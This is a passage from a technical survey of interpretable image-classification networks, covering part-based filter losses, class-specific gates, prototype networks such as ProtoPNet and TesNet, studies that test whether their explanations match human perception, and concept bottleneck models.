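Part interpretability is a stricter version of the overlap score from *Network Dissection*. A filter matches a part in a photograph if the intersection over union between its strongest responses and the labelled part exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.04 in *Network Dissection*. The filter's score is the share of photographs in which it matches its best part. Location instability is the standard deviation, across photographs, of the distance from the filter's peak to a landmark such as the animal's head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. A filter that always responds to the shoulder should have low instability, because its peak should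 stay about the same distance from the head.

The table gives results for six animals, with the ordinary network first in each pair.

| Task and network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal, AlexNet | 0.348, 0.654 | 0.140, 0.088 | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| One animal, VGG-M | 0.357, 0.708 | 0.141, 0.088 | 96.8%, 94.2% |
| One animal, VGG-S | 0.257, 0.390 | 0.139, 0.089 | 97.7%, 95.5% |
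| One animal, VGG-16 | 0.495, 0.770 | 0.139, 0.096 | 98.7%, 95.4% |
| Six animals, VGG-M | 0.502, 0.734 | 0.137, 0.087 | 81.9%, 88.0% |
| Six animals, VGG-S | 0.435, 0.601 | 0.138, 0.082 | 78.2%, 86.1% |
| Six animals, VGG-16 | 0.723, 0.897 | 0.142, 0.075 | 89.7%, 91.6% |

The filters improved on both measures in every case except VGG-S on sheep, where part interpretability fell from 0.287 to 0.251. On two other datasets, one with 30 kinds of animal and one with only birds, location instability also fell by a third to slightly more than half.

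Accuracy fell in every test with a single animal, by 0.2 to 3.3 points across the three datasets. The ordinary networks made few mistakes, so even small drops could be large relative to their error rates. VGG-16's error rate on the six animals more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. In tests with several animals, accuracy rose by up to 8 points. The filter loss may not be the cause of that gain, because the modified networks also had an extra layer and the accuracy comparison included no ordinary network with that layer.

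### How much the mask does by itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with more controls in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*. Adding an ordinary layer lowered location instability on the six animals only slightly, to between 0.125 and 0.136, so depth does not explain the improvement in the filters. The mask explains much more of it, since networks with the mask but no filter loss scored between 0.089 and 0.094, practically the same as networks with both.

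This may be because the mask on the first modified layer passes only one small region of each map to the second. The filter loss does reduce instability in the first modified layer. VGG-16's instability there on the 30 animals was 0.142 for an ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask alone, and 0.118 with the mask and the loss. The loss also made filters more exclusive to one category, although a filter assigned to cats still responds to some dogs. In one version of VGG-16 trained on the six animals, the average peak response was 12 times as high for a filter's own category as for the others, compared with three times as high without the loss.

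Zhang and colleagues also measured what they call semantic purity, the share of a filter's activation that falls inside its mask. For VGG-16 on the six animals, the filter loss raised it from 0.37 to 0.57. Semantic purity is close to what the loss trains directly, so the increase confirms that the training worked but is weak evidence that people can understand the filters better. The part-interpretability score has a similar problem because it uses masked maps, and the mask removes stray responses that lower an ordinary filter's score. Masking also leaves one neat region in each map, even if the filter finds an ear in one photograph and a paw in the next. Location instability is the better test because it compares the peaks across photographs.

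One further experiment used the peak response of a single filter to tell photographs of birds from other photographs. In VGG-16, ordinary filters averaged 72.1% accuracy and part filters 82.4%. Another experiment tested resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. The modified networks were slightly easier to fool on average, though results varied considerably between images. Perhaps this is because they ignore texture and so have less information to use.

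The researchers also named the parts by hand. In the network for horses, 75% of the filters responded to the torso. Many filters can therefore share one part, even though each filter responds to only one. The part names do not explain why the network needs so many torso filters.

### Filters assigned to classes

The filter loss assigns each filter to exactly one category and assumes that categories don't share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need separate filters. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) let the network learn which filters to assign to which classes, and allowed similar classes to share filters. These filters are tied to classes but need not correspond to any particular part.

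The assignment is a table of numbers between 0 and 1, called a gate, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. A gate for four filters in the cat, dog and car classifier might look like this:

| | Whiskers | Floppy ears | Wheels | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each filter's map by that filter's entry in the row for the photograph's correct class. With this gate in place, it has to recognise a cat from whiskers and fur alone. In the other rounds it trains without the gate. It also runs without the gate after training, because choosing the right row requires knowing the correct class. The network does well in both kinds of round if the floppy-ear filter responds weakly to cats even without the gate, since removing the gate then changes little.

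Altogether, training reduces

loss = task loss + λ₁ × task loss with the gate + λ₂ × penalty on the gate

The penalty applies only if the gate's entries add up to more than a set limit. Each filter's largest entry must be 1, so no filter can be blocked for every class. Liang and colleagues considered but decided against giving each filter exactly one class, because classes often share features and gradient descent can't handle entries that jump between 0 and 1. They alternated training rounds with and without the gate because the gate blocks most filters, and the weak training signal that gets through would otherwise have little effect compared with the ordinary signal.

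On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network had 64 filters in its last convolutional layer. Over 20 training runs, each class typically had about six filters of its own, and about four were shared between classes. Accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% after ordinary training. On images of six animals, accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 69.8% with ordinary training to 67.8%. That network had only 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, and the entries of the final gate add up to about 1.6 for each filter, so the average class had the equivalent of 0.8 filters.

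Liang and colleagues then removed filters to test whether the network depended on them. Without the filters that the gate had assigned to planes, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. Removing filters gives better evidence than a tidy activation map because it tests which filters the network uses. The filters also located objects more accurately. For cats, the average overlap between a single filter's map and the cat rose from 0.38 to 0.47.

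This work concerns the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network outputs a class. Knowing that six filters stand for "plane" is useful, but the gate does not show how earlier layers combine the evidence for a plane, which is the harder question. A filter labelled "cat" may also respond to several parts of a cat, or to the sofa behind it if most cats in the training data were indoors.

### Several filters for one concept

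Giving each filter one meaning may be the wrong aim if networks represent concepts with combinations of filters. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that found combinations capture concepts better than single filters do. Its method adds a small module to each layer that selects which filters to use for each image, so that a person can follow the image's path through the network. One penalty makes the selection informative about the image's class, another makes each filter's activity match the selection, and a third limits the number of filters selected.

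Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide the filters in every layer into equal groups before training, then train each group to represent one visual concept without specifying the concept in advance. They object that the mask in Zhang, Wu and Zhu's network removes weak activations completely, which could limit what the network can represent. Their method changes only the loss, and its filter groups can represent colours and scenes as well as object parts.

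The loss has three additional terms. The first makes the filters in a group respond in the same places. It converts each filter's map into probabilities of being active, ψ, and measures the distance between two filters as

D = 2‖ψ₁ - ψ₂‖ / (‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ - ψ₂‖)

where ‖ ‖ adds up absolute values. If one filter is active at positions 1 and 2 and the other at positions 2 and 3, then D = 4/6, or about 0.67. The filters share one of three positions, so their intersection over union is 1/3, and D is one minus that. Unlike an ordinary overlap score, this one changes smoothly with the activations, so gradient descent can use it. The second term penalises activity far from the centre of each filter's active region. The third adds up the size of the weights in each group, which drives whole groups towards zero and leaves the important ones larger.

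To test the method, Varshneya and colleagues made pictures of coloured squares, circles and triangles. There were 15 possible concepts (three colours, three shapes and nine combinations), but the network's only task was to detect whether a picture contained a square. The second layer had detectors for 10 of the concepts with an ordinary penalty on the weights, and for 14 with all three new terms, including several that the task did not require.

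Results on photographs were less consistent. The counts below are the number of distinct concepts with a detector, as defined in *Network Dissection*, summed over the layers.

| Network and training data | Ordinary training | All three terms | Accuracy, ordinary and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 130 | 185 | 51.1%, 50.5% |
| VGG-16, scenes | 315 | 332 | 54.9%, 54.9% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 141 | 56.3%, 55.1% |
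| VGG-16, ImageNet | 259 | 266 | 71.8%, 70.6% |

Most of the large gain for AlexNet on scenes came from the term on the size of the groups' weights, not from getting filters to agree. That term raised the count to 173 by itself, and the other two terms added 12. The gains on ImageNet are small enough that other differences in training could account for them, because Varshneya and colleagues downloaded the ordinary networks but trained their own from scratch. The count also includes only single filters, so it would leave out a group that represents "car" well together if none of its filters passes as a car detector.

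### Raising and lowering class selectivity

A filter that responds to only one class is easy to label, but it isn't obvious that a network should have many of them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether they help by training networks to have more or less class selectivity than they would otherwise develop. Earlier researchers had mostly removed selective filters from trained networks, with conflicting results. Removing filters only affects a network that already depends on them, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective ones.

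They measured each filter's selectivity as

SI = (highest class average - average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A filter with an average response of 6 to cats, 2 to dogs and 0 to cars has an index of (6 - 1)/(6 + 1), or about 0.71. The index is 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. The loss is

loss = task loss - α × mean SI

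so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The mean covers all the convolutional layers. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

Lowering selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet18 had a mean selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = -1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Accuracy matched the ordinary network's when the index reached 0.12, and fell below it with stronger penalties. On CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced the index by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2-point drop.

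Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about 25%, and the drop was steeper on CIFAR-10. The penalty could have produced a high index by making filters inactive on most images, but most filters were still active on at least 80% of images after accuracy had fallen noticeably.

A network could lower its index by spreading each class over several filters, much as the rotation in *Network Dissection* did, without changing what it represents. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using a measure that ignores rotations, and the penalised networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combinations of filters with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed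 about the same. Class information was therefore still easy to recover close to the output.

These results count against the part of the filter loss that ties each filter to one category, but are much less relevant to tying a filter to one part. A filter can have a single clear meaning and still have low selectivity. Suppose the classifier also had to recognise lorries, and one filter responded to wheels, with an average response of 6 for cars, 6 for lorries and 0 for cats and dogs. Its index would be only (6 - 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. Rewarding selectivity would push the filter to stop responding to one of the two vehicles, so the network would have to learn a separate wheel filter for each. Leavitt and Morcos also did not measure whether people found their networks easier or harder to understand.

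Class-specific filters don't always reduce accuracy. Liang and colleagues lost 2 points on ImageNet and nothing on the two smaller datasets. They changed only one layer, but that may not fully explain the difference, since Leavitt and Morcos still saw a similar pattern when they limited their penalty to the last three layers. A more likely reason is that the gate makes the network classify correctly with each class's own filters, while the selectivity reward increases with any difference between classes, useful or not. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional networks on image classification and caution that other tasks could give different results.

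### Unsuitable objects and untested networks

A template with one peak suits a part that appears once and keeps its shape. A filter that responds to both wheels of a car seen from the side fits every template badly. Zhang, Wu and Zhu expect such a pair to end up with separate filters because the surroundings differ, as with an animal's left and right eyes. A long tail that crosses half the picture may not fit the template's fixed shape. Moving bodies also make the results harder to check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake. Its head and tail keep changing their distance from every other part, so location instability would be high even for a perfect filter.

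The paper lists other restrictions. The method assumes one object per image, and it can't represent textures such as a zebra's stripes, which repeat across the body. Early layers mostly detect textures, so the method works only in late ones. Each category also needs its own filters. The VGG networks had 512 in the modified layers, which is plenty for six animals but less than one per class for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

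Even a filter that responds perfectly to one object part doesn't show how the network uses it. AlexNet and the VGG networks have several layers between the last convolutional layer and the scores, and these can combine ears, noses and torsos in ways that the activation maps don't reveal. Zhang and colleagues used a separate post hoc method to estimate how much each part contributed to a prediction. Networks that classify images by comparing them with prototypes, which are stored pieces of training images, make the step from parts to scores explicit.

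The experiments on part filters, class gates and concept groups all used convolutional networks rather than vision transformers, which many recent image models are built on. Most layers in a transformer have no sliding filters, but their activations can still form a grid with one position for each image patch, so someone could match them to templates. Residual connections are a more serious obstacle. They add a layer's input to its output, so one map can mix patterns from several filters. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left out residual networks for this reason, and vision transformers use residual connections throughout. Liang and colleagues did train residual networks with their gate, so the class-specific version may transfer more easily, but their results don't show whether it would work in a transformer.

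## Classification by comparison with learned prototypes, 2018 to 2022

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) in *This Looks Like That*. It replaces the layers after an image classifier's filters with a sum that a person can check. The network compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs, and adds up the similarities for each class. The explanation for a classification is the list of these comparisons. For example, a photograph is classified as a red-bellied woodpecker because the head resembles a stored woodpecker head and the wing resembles a stored wing.

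Some of the same researchers had already built a network whose prototypes represented whole images. It needed a decoder to turn the prototypes back into pictures, and these were not realistic for natural photographs. ProtoPNet needs no decoder because each prototype is the vector of a real patch, which anyone can look up in the training data.

### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier and adds two small ones. From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, they produce a 7 by 7 grid with a vector at each position. The photograph thus becomes 49 points in the embedding space, one for each patch. A prototype is another point in the same space, and its similarity to a patch is

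similarity = log [(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between the two points and ε is a small number that keeps the fraction finite when they coincide. The similarity is near zero for distant points and rises steeply as d approaches zero. For each prototype, the network computes the similarity at all 49 positions and keeps only the highest, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph.

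The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class and adds up the products. The weights start at 1 for the prototype's own class and -0.5 for every other class. Suppose the cat, dog and car classifier has one prototype per class, ε is 0.0001, and the photograph shows a cat:

| Prototype | Closest patch | d² | Similarity | Added to cat | Added to dog | Added to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
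| Whiskers (cat) | Whiskers | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | -2.3 | -2.3 |
| Floppy ear (dog) | Pointed ear | 0.25 | 1.6 | -0.8 | 1.6 | -0.8 |
| Wheel (car) | Eye | 1 | 0.7 | -0.35 | -0.35 | 0.7 |
| Total | | | | 3.45 | -1.05 | -2.4 |

The network classifies the image as a cat mainly because one patch lies very close to the whisker prototype. The bird network works the same way, with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. In the woodpecker example, the similarity was 6.5 for the head and 4.4 for the wing.

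The network itself computes this sum, whereas the decision trees of Wu and colleagues only approximate a network. The sum therefore explains the last step faithfully, though the convolutional layers before that step remain opaque.

### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, it adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to reduce

loss = task loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

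Clst = average over photographs of the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of the correct class

Sep = -(average over photographs of the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of another class)

The cat photograph contributes 0.01 to the clustering term, Clst, and -0.25 to the separation term, Sep. Training lowers both terms by pulling the whisker patch closer to its prototype and pushing the pointed-ear patch away from the floppy-ear prototype. The last layer keeps its starting weights during this stage, so a prototype that also matches other species lowers those species' scores on their own photographs. This favours parts distinctive of one species.

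At this point a prototype is a vector that can't be viewed as an image. The second stage replaces it with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of its class. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the 5% of that photograph that matches it most strongly.

Moving the prototypes changes the scores. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning class leads by enough. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of about 14 points or more, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

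The third stage adjusts the last layer, with a penalty that drives the weights of -0.5 towards zero to discourage the network from classifying something as a cat because it has no wheels. With those weights at zero and the others still at 1, the scores in the example would be 4.6, 1.6 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues also remove prototypes whose closest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since such prototypes usually show background.

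ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of bird photographs, ranged from 76.1% to 80.2% when the photographs were cropped to the bird, depending on which classifier supplied the convolutional layers. It beat the ordinary versions of VGG-16 and VGG-19 by 1.5 and 2.9 points, but fell 0.3 to 3.5 points short of two ResNets and two DenseNets, another family of image classifiers. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but required 30 comparisons per species instead of ten. Single networks reached 72.7% to 75.7% on uncropped photographs.

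### Concept vectors at right angles

This loss has no term that keeps the ten prototypes of one class different from each other. The three prototypes that Chen and colleagues found nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay were all wings, and the three nearest to a photograph of a cardinal were all heads. A list of ten matches may therefore contain only a few independent pieces of evidence.

TesNet, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, changes the geometry to prevent this. It gives each class ten "basis concepts", which are vectors of length one, and measures similarity by the dot product of a patch vector and a concept vector. As in ProtoPNet, the network keeps the highest value over all patches, and each concept vector ends up tied to a real training patch. One new term in the loss pushes the vectors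 of a class towards right angles:

orthonormality loss = Σ over classes ‖B Bᵀ - I‖²

The rows of B are the concept vectors of one class, so B Bᵀ contains all their dot products. I is the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. If a class has the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product of 0.6 appears twice in B Bᵀ, so the loss is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The loss is zero for the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

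Another new term separates the classes. Mixtures of a class's ten vectors fill a ten-dimensional subspace of the embedding space, and training increases the distance between each pair of subspaces:

distance = ‖B₁ᵀB₁ - B₂ᵀB₂‖ / √2

This distance is zero if two classes' vectors span the same subspace, even if the vectors themselves differ, and reaches its maximum of √10 if every direction in one subspace is at right angles to every direction in the other. The 200 species cannot all be that far apart, because the embedding space had 128 dimensions in the VGG versions and 64 in the others, enough for only twelve or six subspaces at right angles to one another. Concepts from different species must therefore overlap, much as features share neurons in superposition.

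The table gives accuracy on cropped images of birds. Wang and colleagues retrained the ordinary networks and ProtoPNet themselves, so these figures differ slightly from those Chen and colleagues reported.

| Convolutional layers | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | TesNet without the two new terms | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.3% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.7% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
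| ResNet-34 | 82.2% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1% | 80.8% | 82.6% | 84.6% |

TesNet beat the ordinary network every time except on photographs of cars, where the difference ranged from 3 points better to 1.7 points worse. About half or more of its gain over ProtoPNet appeared without the two new terms, orthonormality and separation, so that part probably comes from the different similarity measure. The orthonormality term alone added at most 0.7 points and made ResNet-152 1.3 points worse. The separation term then added another 0.7 to 2.4 points.

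The argument for orthogonal vectors therefore depends more on interpretability than on accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's vectors were correlated, while TesNet's were nearly orthogonal. This shows that the loss had its intended effect, but two orthogonal vectors can still both respond to a bird's head, one to its colour and the other to its outline.

### Matches that people cannot see

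*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but experiments are needed to establish whether a prototype means the same to the network as to a viewer.

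In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) required that ProtoPNet rate two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. They found patches that ProtoPNet rated as similar but that look different to a person, and patches for which the reverse was true.

To make dissimilar patches match, they changed the pixels of selected patches by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head, and the network still classified the species correctly. To measure how often this worked, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches to an arbitrary place. They succeeded with at least one of the five on 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, and on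 93% for one built on ResNet-34.

In their other experiment, which needed no attacker, they saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same to people, and left the other 100 species unchanged. This could happen by accident if a dataset came from two sources. Three ProtoPNets trained on the mixture scored 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same compression, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop came from the compressed species, on which accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points.

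The networks had learned to rely on the compression, as the cat detector relied on its watermark, but the explanations did not reveal this and still showed bird parts matched with bird parts. Without the compression, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested remedies. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut the attack's success rate to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 points. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the similarities much more stable, though not completely. Accuracy on the original photographs stayed within 2 points of a normal ProtoPNet's, so a known disturbance can be countered with little loss of accuracy. They present their results as a call for caution, particularly in medical imaging, where a strange match is harder to spot than one between a head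 and a stomach.

### Whether the explanations help people

Human and network similarity might not need to match perfectly if the explanations helped people catch mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. It compared ProtoPNet with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image; and Grad-CAM, which produces a post hoc heatmap.

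In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The photographs showed birds, which most participants could not identify themselves, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names. The distinction results below are for photographs that the network classified correctly.

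| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Picked the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, but they believed its correct ones 20 percentage points more often. This was the largest gap of the four methods, though BagNet's was almost as large. In the distinction task, heatmaps from an ordinary network helped participants more than ProtoPNet's comparisons did. When the network was wrong, however, the heatmaps stopped helping, and participants picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet's wrong predictions in this task, so it remains unknown whether its comparisons help people find the correct class after a mistake.

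Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings showed no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's similarity scores. But the reported correlations, -0.25 (p = 0.49) and -0.52 (p = 0.12), imply only about ten data points each, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

The study is also limited because few participants knew much about machine learning, and they were not required to be bird experts. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations by removing most of the technical detail. An ornithologist with the full explanation might do better. But a full explanation has ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and even the simplified version took participants about twice as long as Grad-CAM. Participants still liked having explanations, and to give them up they wanted a model that was 6 points more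 accurate for low-risk uses and 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Repairs and later tests

ProtoPool, a later design, lets classes share prototypes and scores each prototype by its highest similarity to any patch of the photograph minus its average similarity across all patches (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*). This favours prototypes that respond to one small part of the photograph. For example, a whisker prototype with a peak similarity of 4.6 and an average of 0.6 scores 4.0, while a grass prototype that matches nearly everywhere, with the same peak and an average of 4.2, scores 0.4.

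PIP-Net addresses the similarity gap more directly. It turns each patch vector into a list of shares, one per prototype, that add up to one. Before learning the classes, it trains on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph, with a loss of -log(z′ · z″) for each pair of corresponding patches, where z′ and z″ are their lists. With two prototypes, a patch that gets (0.9, 0.1) in both copies has a loss of 0.2. If the second copy gets (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 1.7. Patches that people see as the same should therefore go to the same prototype, at least under the alterations used in training. A second loss term keeps all the prototypes in use, so the network cannot minimize the first term by assigning every patch to one prototype. PIP-Net has no projection step, and people interpret a prototype by looking at the training patches that activate it.

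*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) offers a different repair, in which users decide whether a prototype mixes several concepts and, if so, how to split it. This can separate a prototype that matches both heads and wings, but it can't reveal that a prototype relies on something users can't see, such as image compression.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, later replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier built on a vision transformer with patches from photographs of cars, and the classifier still identified birds with 85% accuracy. The manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that a prototype can come from a real photograph and work well even if a viewer can't tell from its picture what it detects.

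Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, 13 of them new. Their datasets included images of animals with different backgrounds in training and testing, to check whether the prototypes matched the animal rather than the background. They judged prototype models not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions, citing earlier work on how people use such explanations.

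Even an accurate list of matches can be too short to justify a decision. In an example from Wang and colleagues, TesNet gave a photograph 38.1 points for European goldfinch, but the three matches shown contributed only 16.7 of them. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) studies abductive explanations for prototype networks. These explanations contain enough facts to guarantee the prediction. For the cat photograph, the whisker match alone would not be enough, because a close match to the wheel could outweigh it. The explanation would also need to establish that no patch closely matches a wheel or a floppy ear. Work on the geometry also continues, and *OPAL* (2026) again uses orthonormal prototypes.

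These prototypes have no labels, so a viewer who sees a patch with a red beak has to guess whether the network responds to the colour, the shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for working this out after training. The network is designed to explain its own classifications, but its prototypes still need a post hoc explanation. Other designs are meant to avoid this guesswork by aligning the axes of the embedding space with labelled concepts.

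## Layers whose units stand for named concepts, 2018 to 2025

To give a property such as "red beak" its own unit, researchers need photographs labelled with that property, and labelling takes a lot of work. In the late 2010s, many hoped to avoid labelling by finding a training objective that would give each axis of the embedding space a single meaning.

### Disentangling without labels

Most of these attempts modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, each with some random noise, and the decoder redraws the image from the list. One version, β-VAE, reduces

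loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's noisy output and a fixed distribution in which all the numbers are independent. The less the list reveals about the image, the smaller this term can be. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a larger β leaves less room for information. The hope was that a network short of room would store each independent property of the image, such as an object's size or brightness, in a number of its own. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

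Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that each unit stands for one property. Suppose two or more independent properties z generate the images. Then there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet a change in any one property changes every entry of f(z). Images generated from f(z) would have the same distribution as images generated from z. A method that uses only the images must therefore learn the same units in both cases, and in at least one case those units mix several properties.

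For example, let size s and brightness b be independent and follow the standard bell curve, and define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s - b)/√2

Then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. An object with s = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. If only its size rises to 2, u becomes 2.12 and v becomes 0.71. Unlabelled images give no reason to prefer s and b over u and v. A similar rotation scrambled AlexNet's filters without affecting its accuracy. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

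The theorem applies to arbitrary data. Real images may have structure that a method could exploit, but only if the method's assumptions lead it to one particular solution and the data satisfy those assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had suitable assumptions by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with known properties. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the 2020 journal version, adds that different scores for disentanglement do not always agree.

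Labels distinguish s from u and v. If someone records the size of the object in each image, only s matches the record. Researchers already needed labels to choose a good model, so they had little reason to keep them out of training.

### Concept bottlenecks

Networks that predict named attributes before they predict a class go back at least to 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and adding a loss term that trains each neuron to match its concept's label. The layers up to that point form a function g from the image to the concepts, and the layers after it form a function f from the concepts to the prediction. The prediction for an image x is f(g(x)), so the image can affect it only through the concepts.

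Suppose the cat, dog and car classifier has units for whiskers, floppy ears and wheels. It misclassifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, and the whisker unit outputs 0.1. A person who can see the whiskers sets the unit to 1, and f recomputes the scores. Changing a concept in an ordinary network is much harder, because no single unit represents it.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training produces the same g, but f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

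loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

so a small λ lets the network bend its concepts to suit the task.

They tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and the standard bird photographs. The X-ray task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists rate when they assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird task had 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour. Because the original bird labels were unreliable, the team gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors, and the bird errors are percentages of wrong answers. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear classifiers or regressions that the team later trained on its activations.

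| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Reading the concepts out of a finished network was much less accurate on both tasks, which is a good argument for changing the network before training.

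Koh and colleagues then simulated a person correcting the model's mistakes by replacing predicted concepts with the stored labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected, because its training had weighted the grade so heavily that its concept units no longer represented the concepts they were labeled with.

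Corrections also failed to help the joint model on the birds. Its f took unbounded scores as input instead of probabilities, so the team had to correct a concept by setting its score unusually high or low. Corrections did help a joint model that passed probabilities to f, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the model that passed scores.

No doctors or birdwatchers took part in the simulation, which assumed that people identify bird concepts perfectly. For birds, the step from concepts to label, f, was a single linear layer with one weight for each concept and species, but for X-rays it was a small three-layer network, which is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues found that corrections were less effective when the X-ray version was also linear, but could not explain why.

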